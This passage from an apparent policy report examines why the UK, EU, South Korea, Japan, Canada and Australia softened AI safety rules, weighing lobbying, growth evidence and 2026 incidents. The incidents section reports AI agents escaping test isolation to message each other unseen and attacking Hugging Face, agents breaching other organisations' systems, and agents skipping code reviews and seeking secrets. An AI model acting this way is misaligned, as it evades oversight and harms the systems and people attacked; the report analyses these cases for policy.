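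The release also made an older argument more persuasive, namely that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal article critical of the growth turn, calls this claim the "Regulation Sacrifice". Companies had used similar threats before. In May 2023, the head of OpenAI said the company might leave the EU over its planned rules, and the EU later passed them.

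The idea that the warnings of 2023 had failed is harder to test because few of them specified when harm would occur. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Developers did not pause, and by early 2025 they had released better models without a catastrophe. Anne Bouverot's "science fiction" remark in Paris suggests that some officials had lost patience with such warnings.

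The technical evidence, however, was becoming more worrying. Studies had found that GPT-4-level models could slightly help a lay person, but not an expert, carry out a biological attack. Ritchie and colleagues note that OpenAI rated the later o1 and o3 as "medium" risks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which by its own definition meant they could meaningfully help experts. Britain, Japan and Canada kept their safety institutes and promised or provided more resources for them, which suggests that their governments still believed in the danger.

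The lack of finished standards explains part of the EU's delay and, at most, some of South Korea's grace period. It doesn't explain the turn in Britain and Canada, which had no AI law in force.

### What companies spent, and what they got

The EU's transparency register gives the best figures on lobbying. The technology industry's declared annual spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The analysis was by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which also counted 890 full-time technology lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 two years earlier (Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*). MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reported that the industry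 lobbied on AI more than any other subject in the first half of the year.

But higher spending does not reliably bring lighter rules. Spending rose by 16.5% between 2021 and 2023, while the EU was writing the AI Act and adding duties for general-purpose models. It rose by 33.6% over the next two years.

Companies also had far better access than their critics. Of 138 attendees at five Commission workshops on the digital package, 114 came from companies and nine from civil society, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). LobbyControl also found that Meta, which declares more than €10 million a year in lobbying spending, coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" less than two weeks after Draghi's report. At least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or were close partners.

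These figures are approximate because organisations declare their own spending. LobbyControl thought 16 of the 189 organisations that declared at least €1 million had given implausibly high figures, and it suspected others of declaring too little. The two groups also campaign for stricter lobbying rules. There are no comparable figures for the other four governments, so the lobbying explanation is harder to test outside the EU.

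Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared industry demands with the Commission's proposals. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) examined eight changes closely and found that seven matched the positions of large technology companies or their associations. The comparison covers data protection as well as AI, and it ends with the Commission's proposals. The table follows three of the AI demands through to the final law.

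| Demand | Made by | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards appear | DIGITALEUROPE | Six or 12 months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, with final deadlines | Fixed dates at those deadlines |
| End registration for providers who decide their system is not high-risk | Dot Europe, an industry association | Accepted | Rejected, though providers register less information |
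| Pause the whole AI Act | Meta | Rejected | Rejected |

The delay resembles what DIGITALEUROPE wanted, but Draghi and several governments had also called for one, and the standards were in fact late. We therefore can't tell from the similarity whether lobbying caused the delay. The largest American developers got no relief from their duties on general-purpose models, and Meta later complained that the Commission's digital package "falls significantly short".

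### The five governments compared

| Cause | UK | EU | South Korea | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak growth, tight budgets | Fits: growth "mission", July 2024 | Fits: Draghi report, September 2024 | Partly: goal of becoming a top-three AI power, September 2025 | Fits: worry about lagging, 2025 | Fits: Carney's productivity aims, 2025 |
| New government | Does not fit: Labour promised a law, July 2024 | Partly: new Parliament and Commission in 2024, same president | Partly: new president in June 2025, but a lenient law from December 2024 | Does not fit: same ruling party, 2024–2025 | Fits: new prime minister, March 2025 |
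| Lobbying | Unclear: ministers courted investors, 2024 | Partly: record spending in 2025, mixed results | Partly: companies wanted more time, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear: companies disliked parts of AIDA, 2022–2024 |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Possible: the bill slipped from spring 2025 | Weak: simplification began in October 2024 | Weak: the law passed in December 2024 | Weak: the study group began in July 2024 | Possible only for the choice not to revive AIDA, 2025 |
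| Warnings not borne out | Does not fit: Kyle said dangerous capabilities had risen, February 2025 | Does not fit: frontier duties began, August 2025 | Partly: ministry said no model met the safety threshold, January 2026 | Does not fit: plan to double institute staff, December 2025 | Does not fit: more money for the institute, June 2026 |
| Unready rules | Does not fit: no published bill by mid-2026 | Fits: standards missed their April 2025 deadline | Partly: late draft decree, September 2025 | Does not apply: no binding duties in 2024 | Does not fit: no law in force |

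Concern about growth is the only cause that fits all five at least partly. A country's reputation for caution was poor evidence of what it would do next. After the Paris summit, GIGA, a German research institute, placed Germany and France among the more cautious countries, but both backed the AI Act delay that November. GIGA put Canada in a middle group with Australia, which had its own plan for AI rules.

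### Australia as a check

Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024 and dropped them on 2 December 2025. Labor governed throughout, though Ed Husic, the industry minister behind the proposal, left the cabinet after the May 2025 election. The guardrails never became law, so late standards could not have been the reason for dropping them.

The documents point mainly to productivity. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked the Productivity Commission, an official economic adviser, to recommend reforms that would raise productivity. The interim version of its *Harnessing data and digital technology* records that the Commission received the request on 13 December 2024, after Trump's election but before he took office.

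In August 2025 the Commission advised the government to pause the guardrails and treat AI-specific laws as "a last resort". It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and raise labour productivity by 4.3% (Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*). It did not measure how much of that growth the guardrails would have prevented. The advice came shortly before Chalmers's roundtable on economic reform, while the government was still preparing to regulate AI (Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*).

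The government chose to rely on existing law in its National AI Plan that December. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) said business had got what it wanted, although the plan also went some way towards meeting unions' demands. The University of Melbourne article *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* called the decision out of step with public opinion. The Productivity Commission sent its final report eight days after the plan's release, so only its interim advice could have influenced the decision.

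The Australian government also gave a new AI Safety Institute the job of testing AI and monitoring its risks, as IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* explains. Like Britain and Canada, it paid for expertise while dropping a planned law, which is hard to explain if it didn't believe AI was dangerous. Australia's case therefore supports the growth explanation and is consistent with business lobbying. It doesn't rule out American influence, since the decision came after January 2025. The decision also came 13 days after the European Commission proposed its own delay.

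### How much can be attributed

Researchers disagree about the causes, and most of their work concerns the EU. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* (Wójtowicz 2026) places the AI Omnibus in a broader turn toward deregulation that entered a new phase with Draghi's report and one by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. But according to the summary from Wójtowicz's institute, PISM in Warsaw, legislators adopted the Omnibus under pressure from the United States and American technology companies.

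Internet Policy Review's *Deregulatory avant-garde* disputes explanations centred on Washington, Germany or large companies. It finds that many of the smaller EU states now leading the push for deregulation were already sceptical of the EU's digital laws when others were praising them. If this is right, part of the change in Brussels came from existing sceptics gaining influence.

Governments also gave one another reasons to hold back, so their decisions are not independent evidence. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes Japan's change of approach partly to other major countries' growing doubts about strict rules. The EU's delays helped persuade South Korea to offer a grace period, and Canada said it would not regulate alone.

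The end of AIDA, South Korea's low maximum fine and Japan's light law still have fairly clear domestic causes. The EU's delay of its high-risk duties had several causes that are hard to separate.

Nobody can yet say how much growth, investors or Washington influenced Britain's decision to abandon its bill, or Canada's decision not to replace AIDA's frontier duties. There are more plausible causes than governments to compare, and two of the causes, the release of DeepSeek's model and the start of Trump's presidency, came on the same day. British cabinet papers from 2025 might help, but the National Archives will not normally receive them until about 2045.

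Ministers' own accounts do little to explain the turn. Kyle in Britain and Champagne in Canada had both argued that AI laws would help growth by giving investors certainty. Within two years their governments were citing growth as a reason to do without those laws. Growth was the goal throughout, so an explanation has to show why ministers stopped believing that laws would serve it. They have not published any evidence that changed their minds.

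## Did safety rules hold back growth?

Researchers, companies and the European Commission produced figures on whether rules slow growth, and both sides used them. Most concern data protection or regulation in general, partly because the AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet applied to anyone.

### Delayed models

A January article in Fortune (2025) blamed European law for delays to OpenAI's video tool Sora, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and AI products from Meta and Apple. The first AI Act rules would not take effect for another two weeks, and Sora was unavailable in the UK as well as the EU.

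GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined such cases more systematically. It compared the availability in Europe and the US of 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The total of 68 cases evidently counts a model twice if it was affected in both markets.

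They used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each case, and tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The main legal obstacle was data protection, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

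The UK has no general AI law, but companies still held back 7% of releases there. Its data-protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, so much of the European problem would probably exist without the AI Act. The EU's rate was four percentage points higher, a difference of about 15 releases in eight years. GovAI attributes this difference mainly to the EU's stricter enforcement of data-protection law and slower guidance on how that law applies to language models.

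This comparison is imperfect because a company may plan a single launch for all of Europe. An EU rule could then also delay a British release, and some of the 7% would be due to EU rules.

Delays became less common over time, which also counts against blaming the AI Act. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, the researchers found none that companies had delayed or withheld in either market. The Act's duties on general-purpose models already applied by then, but without fines, so companies may yet become more cautious.

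*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported GovAI's findings on 29 June 2026, the day the Council adopted the AI Omnibus, so they came too late to influence that law. The EU had eased the AI Act ahead of the GDPR, the law GovAI found to be an obstacle.

It is hard to say how much harm the delays did. The percentages count a short delay the same as a permanent refusal, and a minor update the same as a major new model. Meta held back about 26% of its releases in the EU, far above the average. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while the model ranked first, but European developers could build products on it as soon as American ones could.

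GovAI names no sponsor in its summary, and the study has not been formally peer reviewed. Study co-author John Lidiard told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should treat such delays as one factor when they design rules. He did not call for repealing any law.

### The 40% figure

A more dramatic claim is that European companies spend 40% of their IT budgets on "compliance-related costs". This is the businesses' own estimate, from a survey by the research firm Strand Partners that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, paid for (AWS's *Building trust in AI*, 2025). The survey's 2026 edition, which covered 17,000 businesses, put the share at 42% (Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI but startups signal early warning*).

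The figure covers all kinds of compliance. Amazon's summary does not give the wording of the question, so it is unclear whether companies counted cybersecurity or tax reporting. They are very unlikely to have meant the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which had not taken effect in either year.

Readers could easily get the wrong impression, though. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European businesses, AWS report finds* gave the 40% figure in the same sentence as a finding that most companies struggled to interpret the Act. An AWS representative quoted in ITPro's *Regulatory uncertainty is holding back AI adoption* described a broader problem, the confusing overlap between the AI Act, the GDPR and copyright law.

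A rough calculation shows that the AI Act could account for very little of the 42%. Forrester's *Europe's 2026 Tech Spend Exceeds €1.5 Trillion* forecasts total European technology spending for 2026, and 42% of €1.5 trillion is €630 billion. The Commission's highest estimate for the cost of the high-risk duties, including compliance checks, is about €600 million a year, roughly a thousandth of that amount. The two figures do not cover exactly the same spenders, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

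The survey also found that 42% of European businesses used AI in 2025, whereas Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the figure at about 20%, according to Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe*, a study commissioned by Google. This may be because the survey counted even email filters and spell-checkers, as the newsletter Superintelligence's *Unlocking Europe's AI Potential 2026* (2026) points out. If businesses defined AI that broadly, they may also have used a broad definition of compliance.

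AWS has a commercial interest in lighter rules and wider use of the cloud, though that doesn't make the survey wrong. In it, 81% of the businesses said their compliance costs had risen over three years. This is evidence that companies find European regulation expensive, but it provides almost no evidence about the cost of AI safety.

Industry has also estimated the cost of the AI Act itself. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* warns that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20%. Even at €600 million a year, the high-risk duties would take more than fifty years to cost €31 billion. The article also cites companies that DIGITALEUROPE says abandoned AI projects because of the extra regulation. Yet in February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wrote that the "most consequential compliance burdens" for European industry came from two other laws, the Data Act and the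 Cyber Resilience Act.

There is better evidence that a digital law can deter investors, but it concerns the GDPR. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, reports that American investors made 13% fewer venture capital deals in the EU after the GDPR took effect. The effect later weakened, which suggests that investors partly adapted.

### What the Commission expected to save

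The European Commission estimates that the AI Omnibus would save at most €433 million a year, which is the only official figure for the value of softening the AI Act. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows how officials reached that estimate.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End the duty on companies to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies using AI, at €1,000 each | €222.75 million |
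| Delay the high-risk duties until standards are ready | Costs 34% higher without standards | €68–204 million |
| Centralise some supervision in the AI Office | 62 fewer officials across Europe | €3.7 million |
| Lighter documentation for companies just above the size limit for small businesses | 1,250 companies, at €2,000 each | €2.5 million |
| End registration for providers who decide their system is not high-risk | 1,485 companies, at €100 each | €148,500 |

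At least half of the expected saving came from removing the duty to train staff, which Parliament and the Council had added to the Commission's original proposal for the Act. The estimate of €1,000 per company was little more than a guess, since the Commission admitted that average training costs were difficult to estimate. The final law kept the registration duty and a softer form of the training duty, so the true saving is probably smaller.

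The estimated saving from the delay may instead be too low. The Commission had asked companies in its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early preparation, how much more compliance would cost without standards. A fifth expected an increase of over 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. With 80% for the first group and the midpoints for the next two, the average is 34% only if the companies that gave no figure expected no increase. Leaving those companies out raises the average to 57% and the estimated saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

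News reports did not always match the table. Eunews (2025) reported that lighter documentation for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year, almost a hundred times the Commission's figure for that change. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gave a headline saving of up to €5 billion by 2029 for the whole digital package, but the German AI Association quoted that figure in a paper about the AI Omnibus alone.

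The Commission also counted the savings from its changes but not the costs. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objects to this omission. It argues that governments would have to pay for the AI training they were supposed to encourage, and that authorities might spend more enforcing the law with less information. Under the Commission's own guidance, officials should weigh such indirect costs against savings.

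Even the highest estimate, €433 million, is only about 0.05% of the extra investment Draghi called for in Europe, which was up to €800 billion a year. Lighter rules might also encourage companies to launch products they would otherwise have abandoned. That might be worth far more than the savings on paperwork, but the Commission did not estimate it.

### Other reasons Europe lags

A shortage of capital is a stronger explanation than safety rules for Europe's weakness at the frontier. The EU accounts for 7.5% of global investment in AI, according to The Parliament Magazine. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* describes Europe's structural disadvantage in raising money on the scale frontier models need, and recommends a unified European capital market.

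Developers need chips and electricity as well as money. Britain's public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second) within a year of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. But the country's main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Repealing a safety law would not supply the missing chips or power, and Europe's high electricity prices make new data centres more expensive to run.

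The divided European market is harder to separate from regulation, because differences between national rules are part of what divides it. Superintelligence reports an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a 110% tariff on services. GITEX Europe, a technology trade fair, restated this as a tariff on "innovation". The IMF's figure supports making national rules more alike, which was one purpose of the AI Act.

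In the AWS survey, half of businesses said a lack of AI and digital skills was also holding them back, and companies took an average of 6.8 months to hire someone with the right digital skills.

In the same survey, 56% of the start-ups that would consider leaving Europe mentioned better funding elsewhere, while 40% mentioned more favourable or predictable regulation, the least common of the five reasons reported. But when asked what would persuade them to stay, 65% chose clearer, more proportionate and stable regulation. Founders apparently care about rules, even if money is a more common reason to leave. Their wish for stability also counts against repeatedly changing the AI Act.

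### What happened after the rules softened

So far there is little sign that softer rules brought growth, largely because it is too early to tell. The AI Omnibus had been in force for about four months by early December 2026, and most surveys of business adoption are annual.

AI use in Europe was already rising quickly before July 2026, under the old timetable. In the AWS survey, the share of European businesses using AI grew from 33% in 2024 to 42% in 2025 and 54% in 2026, and reported growth in technology investment also increased each year. The AI Act did not stop adoption, though adoption might have risen faster without it. Investors also promised €150 billion for European AI at the Paris summit, when the original deadlines still stood, though some may have expected the EU to relax them.

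The evidence from Canada does not settle the question either. AI adoption there roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026, but AIDA never took effect, so its end did not free companies from any duty. In Britain, the extra computing capacity came from public spending. There are no comparable before-and-after figures for South Korea's grace period, and Japan had no strict AI law to soften.

The Commission acted as if the problem remained after the AI Omnibus. The plan for industrial AI that von der Leyen received on 30 November 2026 still lists simpler regulation as a condition for success, alongside better data sharing, targeted financing and the certification of AI models, IO+ reported. It also sets a goal of raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. The inclusion of certification suggests that the Commission thinks some checks on AI help adoption.

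A badly designed safety rule could still hold back growth, but nobody has shown that the allies' AI safety rules had done so by 2026. Ritchie and colleagues warn that a developer may leave a market as small as Britain's if it faces requirements there that it does not already meet elsewhere. They recommend that Britain build on existing international commitments and the EU's requirements, so that complying would add little to what developers already do.

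### What a sound test would need

The high-risk duties will allow a better test when they begin in December 2027. Researchers could compare software the Act covers, such as hiring programs, with similar business software it does not cover, in both the EU and the UK.

Suppose that investment in hiring software then grows by 6% a year in the EU and 10% in the UK, while investment in accounting software, which is not high-risk under the AI Act, grows by 7% and 10%. The EU trails by four percentage points in hiring software and three in accounting software. Three of the four points probably have causes other than the Act, such as scarcer capital, and only the remaining point could reasonably be attributed to it.

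Researchers would need to start collecting data well before the duties begin, because companies react to announcements as well as laws. They would also have to account for the exemption of systems already on sale, which gives companies a reason to launch shortly before the deadline. A fall in new products in early 2028 might mean only that companies had released them a few months earlier.

The researchers should also measure what the rules achieve, such as whether hiring programs reject fewer people unfairly. A rule that slows growth somewhat may still be worth having. That judgement is much harder for frontier models, because a prevented catastrophe does not appear in any statistics.

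## Did the turn survive the incidents of 2026?

In 2026 AI systems began to do what governments had only warned about at Bletchley. Anthropic's Mythos could carry out serious cyberattacks. In July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another in a test found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Anthropic found comparable incidents when it checked its own agents. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that four versions of Claude had breached other organisations' systems. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, also pointed to growing reports of agents attacking government bodies in Australia,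 the US and Canada.

Allied leaders soon started talking about safety again, but by early December few of them had changed the law.

### Britain: from a pledge to a clause

Most of the British argument concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would have let ministers switch off a data centre or AI system if it posed a catastrophic risk. It would also have required data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, but allowed them to challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the idea but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

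Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, the head of a British cloud company welcomed the proposal but said the other half of the problem was Britain's dependence on foreign technology. A British switch would work only on machines in Britain, and most developers of the most advanced models are American or Chinese.

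Ministers' position was hard to follow. Andy Burnham told Labour's autumn conference that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to put AI "centre stage" and develop a global code. At the same conference Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, claimed that Britain had already in effect banned "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

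Narayan's legal claim was too strong. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that a developer may lawfully train a model on licensed material, and that one who uses unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Even a real ban on training such models in Britain would not affect those built in California and used in British hospitals. Narayan himself said in a speech on 12 October that much of the technology that would shape Britain's economy and national security came from abroad.

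In that speech he warned that a major cyberattack like a recent breach of Australian health care was "likely, if not inevitable". He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. He also said two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems.

The announcement accompanying the speech was more cautious. The government would "explore" strengthening the bill and look at how people could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained to ITPro that there was "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an attack, such as power companies, and not to the developer of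 the AI system involved.

Her criticism was fair when she made it, but a week later the government tabled an amendment that partly addressed it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment's purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Ministers would settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

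Accounts differ on how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers carry out tests, and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" just because an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both could be right if the clause covers many companies but applies only after something has gone wrong. It would then be a power to investigate, much weaker than the power a peer had asked for in June to delay a release.

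When the Commons debated the Lords' changes on 24 November, Chi Onwurah asked the responsible minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

Miller's own company, HelmGuard, shows why the reporting trigger matters. It found its AI agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident. Under the bill, a company in that position would not have to report the near miss. Regulators would probably learn about an agent's dangerous behaviour only after it had succeeded somewhere else.

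Smith, arguing from the growth side, objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage, leaving Parliament about one day to examine it. She also feared that stricter rules would slow Britain's access to the foreign models it needs to defend itself. She cited GovAI's figures on delayed releases, but these are weak support because GovAI attributed the delays mainly to data-protection law. Her point that Britain depends on foreign models is stronger, since Washington had withheld new models from AISI that September before restoring access.

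Some peers thought the bill did too little. Lord Tarassenko wanted to give AISI statutory powers, and Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator because the bill covered only 12 infrastructure sectors. The government rejected a single regulator. By then, the department that had drafted the bill no longer existed, and another had taken over the bill, with 64 government amendments.

The bill was still not law in early December. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill's main reporting duties would require organisations such as data centres and IT providers to report a serious incident within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours and then tell the customers affected.

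If an American company's AI agent broke into a British data centre, its operator would have to report the attack, and ministers could probably demand information from the agent's developer. But nothing in the published accounts of the bill suggests that the developer would also have to report the incident, or to have tested the agent before release.

### "Guardrails for growth"

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is the most detailed British plan. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. The committee praises AISI but points out that it is not a regulator. AISI may not hear about an incident, and it cannot make a company act when the two disagree about a risk.

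When the committee questioned developers, they promised not to release unsafe models. But it found that each company defined "unsafe" for itself and judged its own models against that definition. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discouraged staff from speaking up, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

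The MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, block a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. One worry is that developers would share less with AISI if it could block their products. Giving that power to a separate regulator might ease the worry, although developers would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator.

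This goes well beyond the bill Labour promised in 2024, because Peter Kyle had never mentioned a power to stop training.

The committee still presented safety as a route to growth. It argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that the year's incidents had damaged that trust. It also hoped that Britain could export AI testing services. Using OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, it calculated a gain of up to £38 billion in annual output. The same calculation with the lowest estimate gives about £12 billion. These figures don't show how much of the gain depends on regulation, so they leave the trust argument about as well supported as it was in 2025.

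### Burnham's "tipping point"

Twelve days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, and read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported one of the trends behind the warning. The length of cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 AISI estimated the doubling time at under five months.

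This was a larger change of tone than anything Narayan had said in October. Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give AI its own minister in the cabinet, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He now said that the world was at a tipping point and proposed four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published in a transcript:

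- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on these in a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's previous meeting, in Miami. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

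The table compares the committee's ten gaps with the cyber bill and Burnham's statement. "None" means that neither contained a matching proposal.

| Gap identified by the MPs | Closest item in the cyber bill or Burnham's statement |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk | None |
| No legal power to get access to models | The bill's AI clause, probably only after an incident |
| No independent check of developers' safety claims | Third principle; AISI's offer to evaluate models |
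| Too few controls on training, testing and internal use | First principle, in general terms |
| No compulsory safety assessment before release | None beyond AISI's voluntary tests |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | The bill, for operators; second principle, for developers |
| No power to stop unsafe development or release | None |
| Too few safeguards for models that no one can recall after release | Fourth principle, in part |
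| Weak rules on liability and compensation | None |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None |

The first gap is an old one. Ministers in Seoul had promised to work on thresholds of severe risk in 2024.

Burnham's principles contain no British duties, which is unsurprising because they were meant for an international agreement. Until such an agreement exists, most of them depend on developers' consent. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the laboratories would accept the new principles. Burnham said that even some people in the laboratories thought governments needed to intervene, but he did not say what any company had agreed to.

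The US is a larger obstacle. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted Burnham's statement with Donald Trump's claim in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The US belongs to the G20, and a compact without it would leave out the government with the most power over the leading developers. A compact that Trump would sign might be as mild as the New Delhi declaration.

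The extra money was more certain. The Budget included £120 million for AISI, nearly two years' spending at its existing level, and £165 million for work on AI and biological threats, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Another £60 million was for cyber defences that use AI. These three items were just over half of a package of more than £600 million, which also supported British AI companies, chip design and skills.

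Burnham also cited an attack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some online services down in late November. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. He added that reports of such attacks were rising fast, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more in November than from May to October.

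These attacks are better evidence for stronger cyber defences than for controls on new frontier models. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and that AI gave them speed, persistence and low costs rather than new abilities, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. A hospital that promptly fixed its software would be safer from such attacks whatever Anthropic or OpenAI released next. The Hugging Face attack is a stronger argument for controls on frontier developers, because a developer's own agents carried it out during a test. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late, which is why the MPs also wanted controls on training and testing.

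Like the campaigners, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for law. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that he had published principles for AI legislation in November, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

### The EU questions developers and hurries industry

The European Commission could respond to the incidents without a new law, because it already had powers over developers of general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that the Commission sent its first requests for information in September and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details in November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their security and safety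 practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

British ministers could not yet back such questions to an American developer with the threat of a fine. But questions are an early step in enforcement. The Commission can then evaluate a model, fine its developer and remove the model from the European market.

An open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, urged the EU to use all of these powers. Three research and campaign groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist based in the US. They complained that the AI Act's strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used or how their models performed in tests, and wanted the EU to be able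 to verify these claims. British MPs had identified much the same weakness in a voluntary system, so making the duties legally binding does not remove the weakness unless the authority also has enough skilled staff.

Ursula von der Leyen had gone further than the Act in her State of the Union speech on 16 September. She called for "pacing" the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, as Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported. The Act sets safety duties but doesn't limit how fast models are developed, so her call for pacing was an appeal to developers and other governments.

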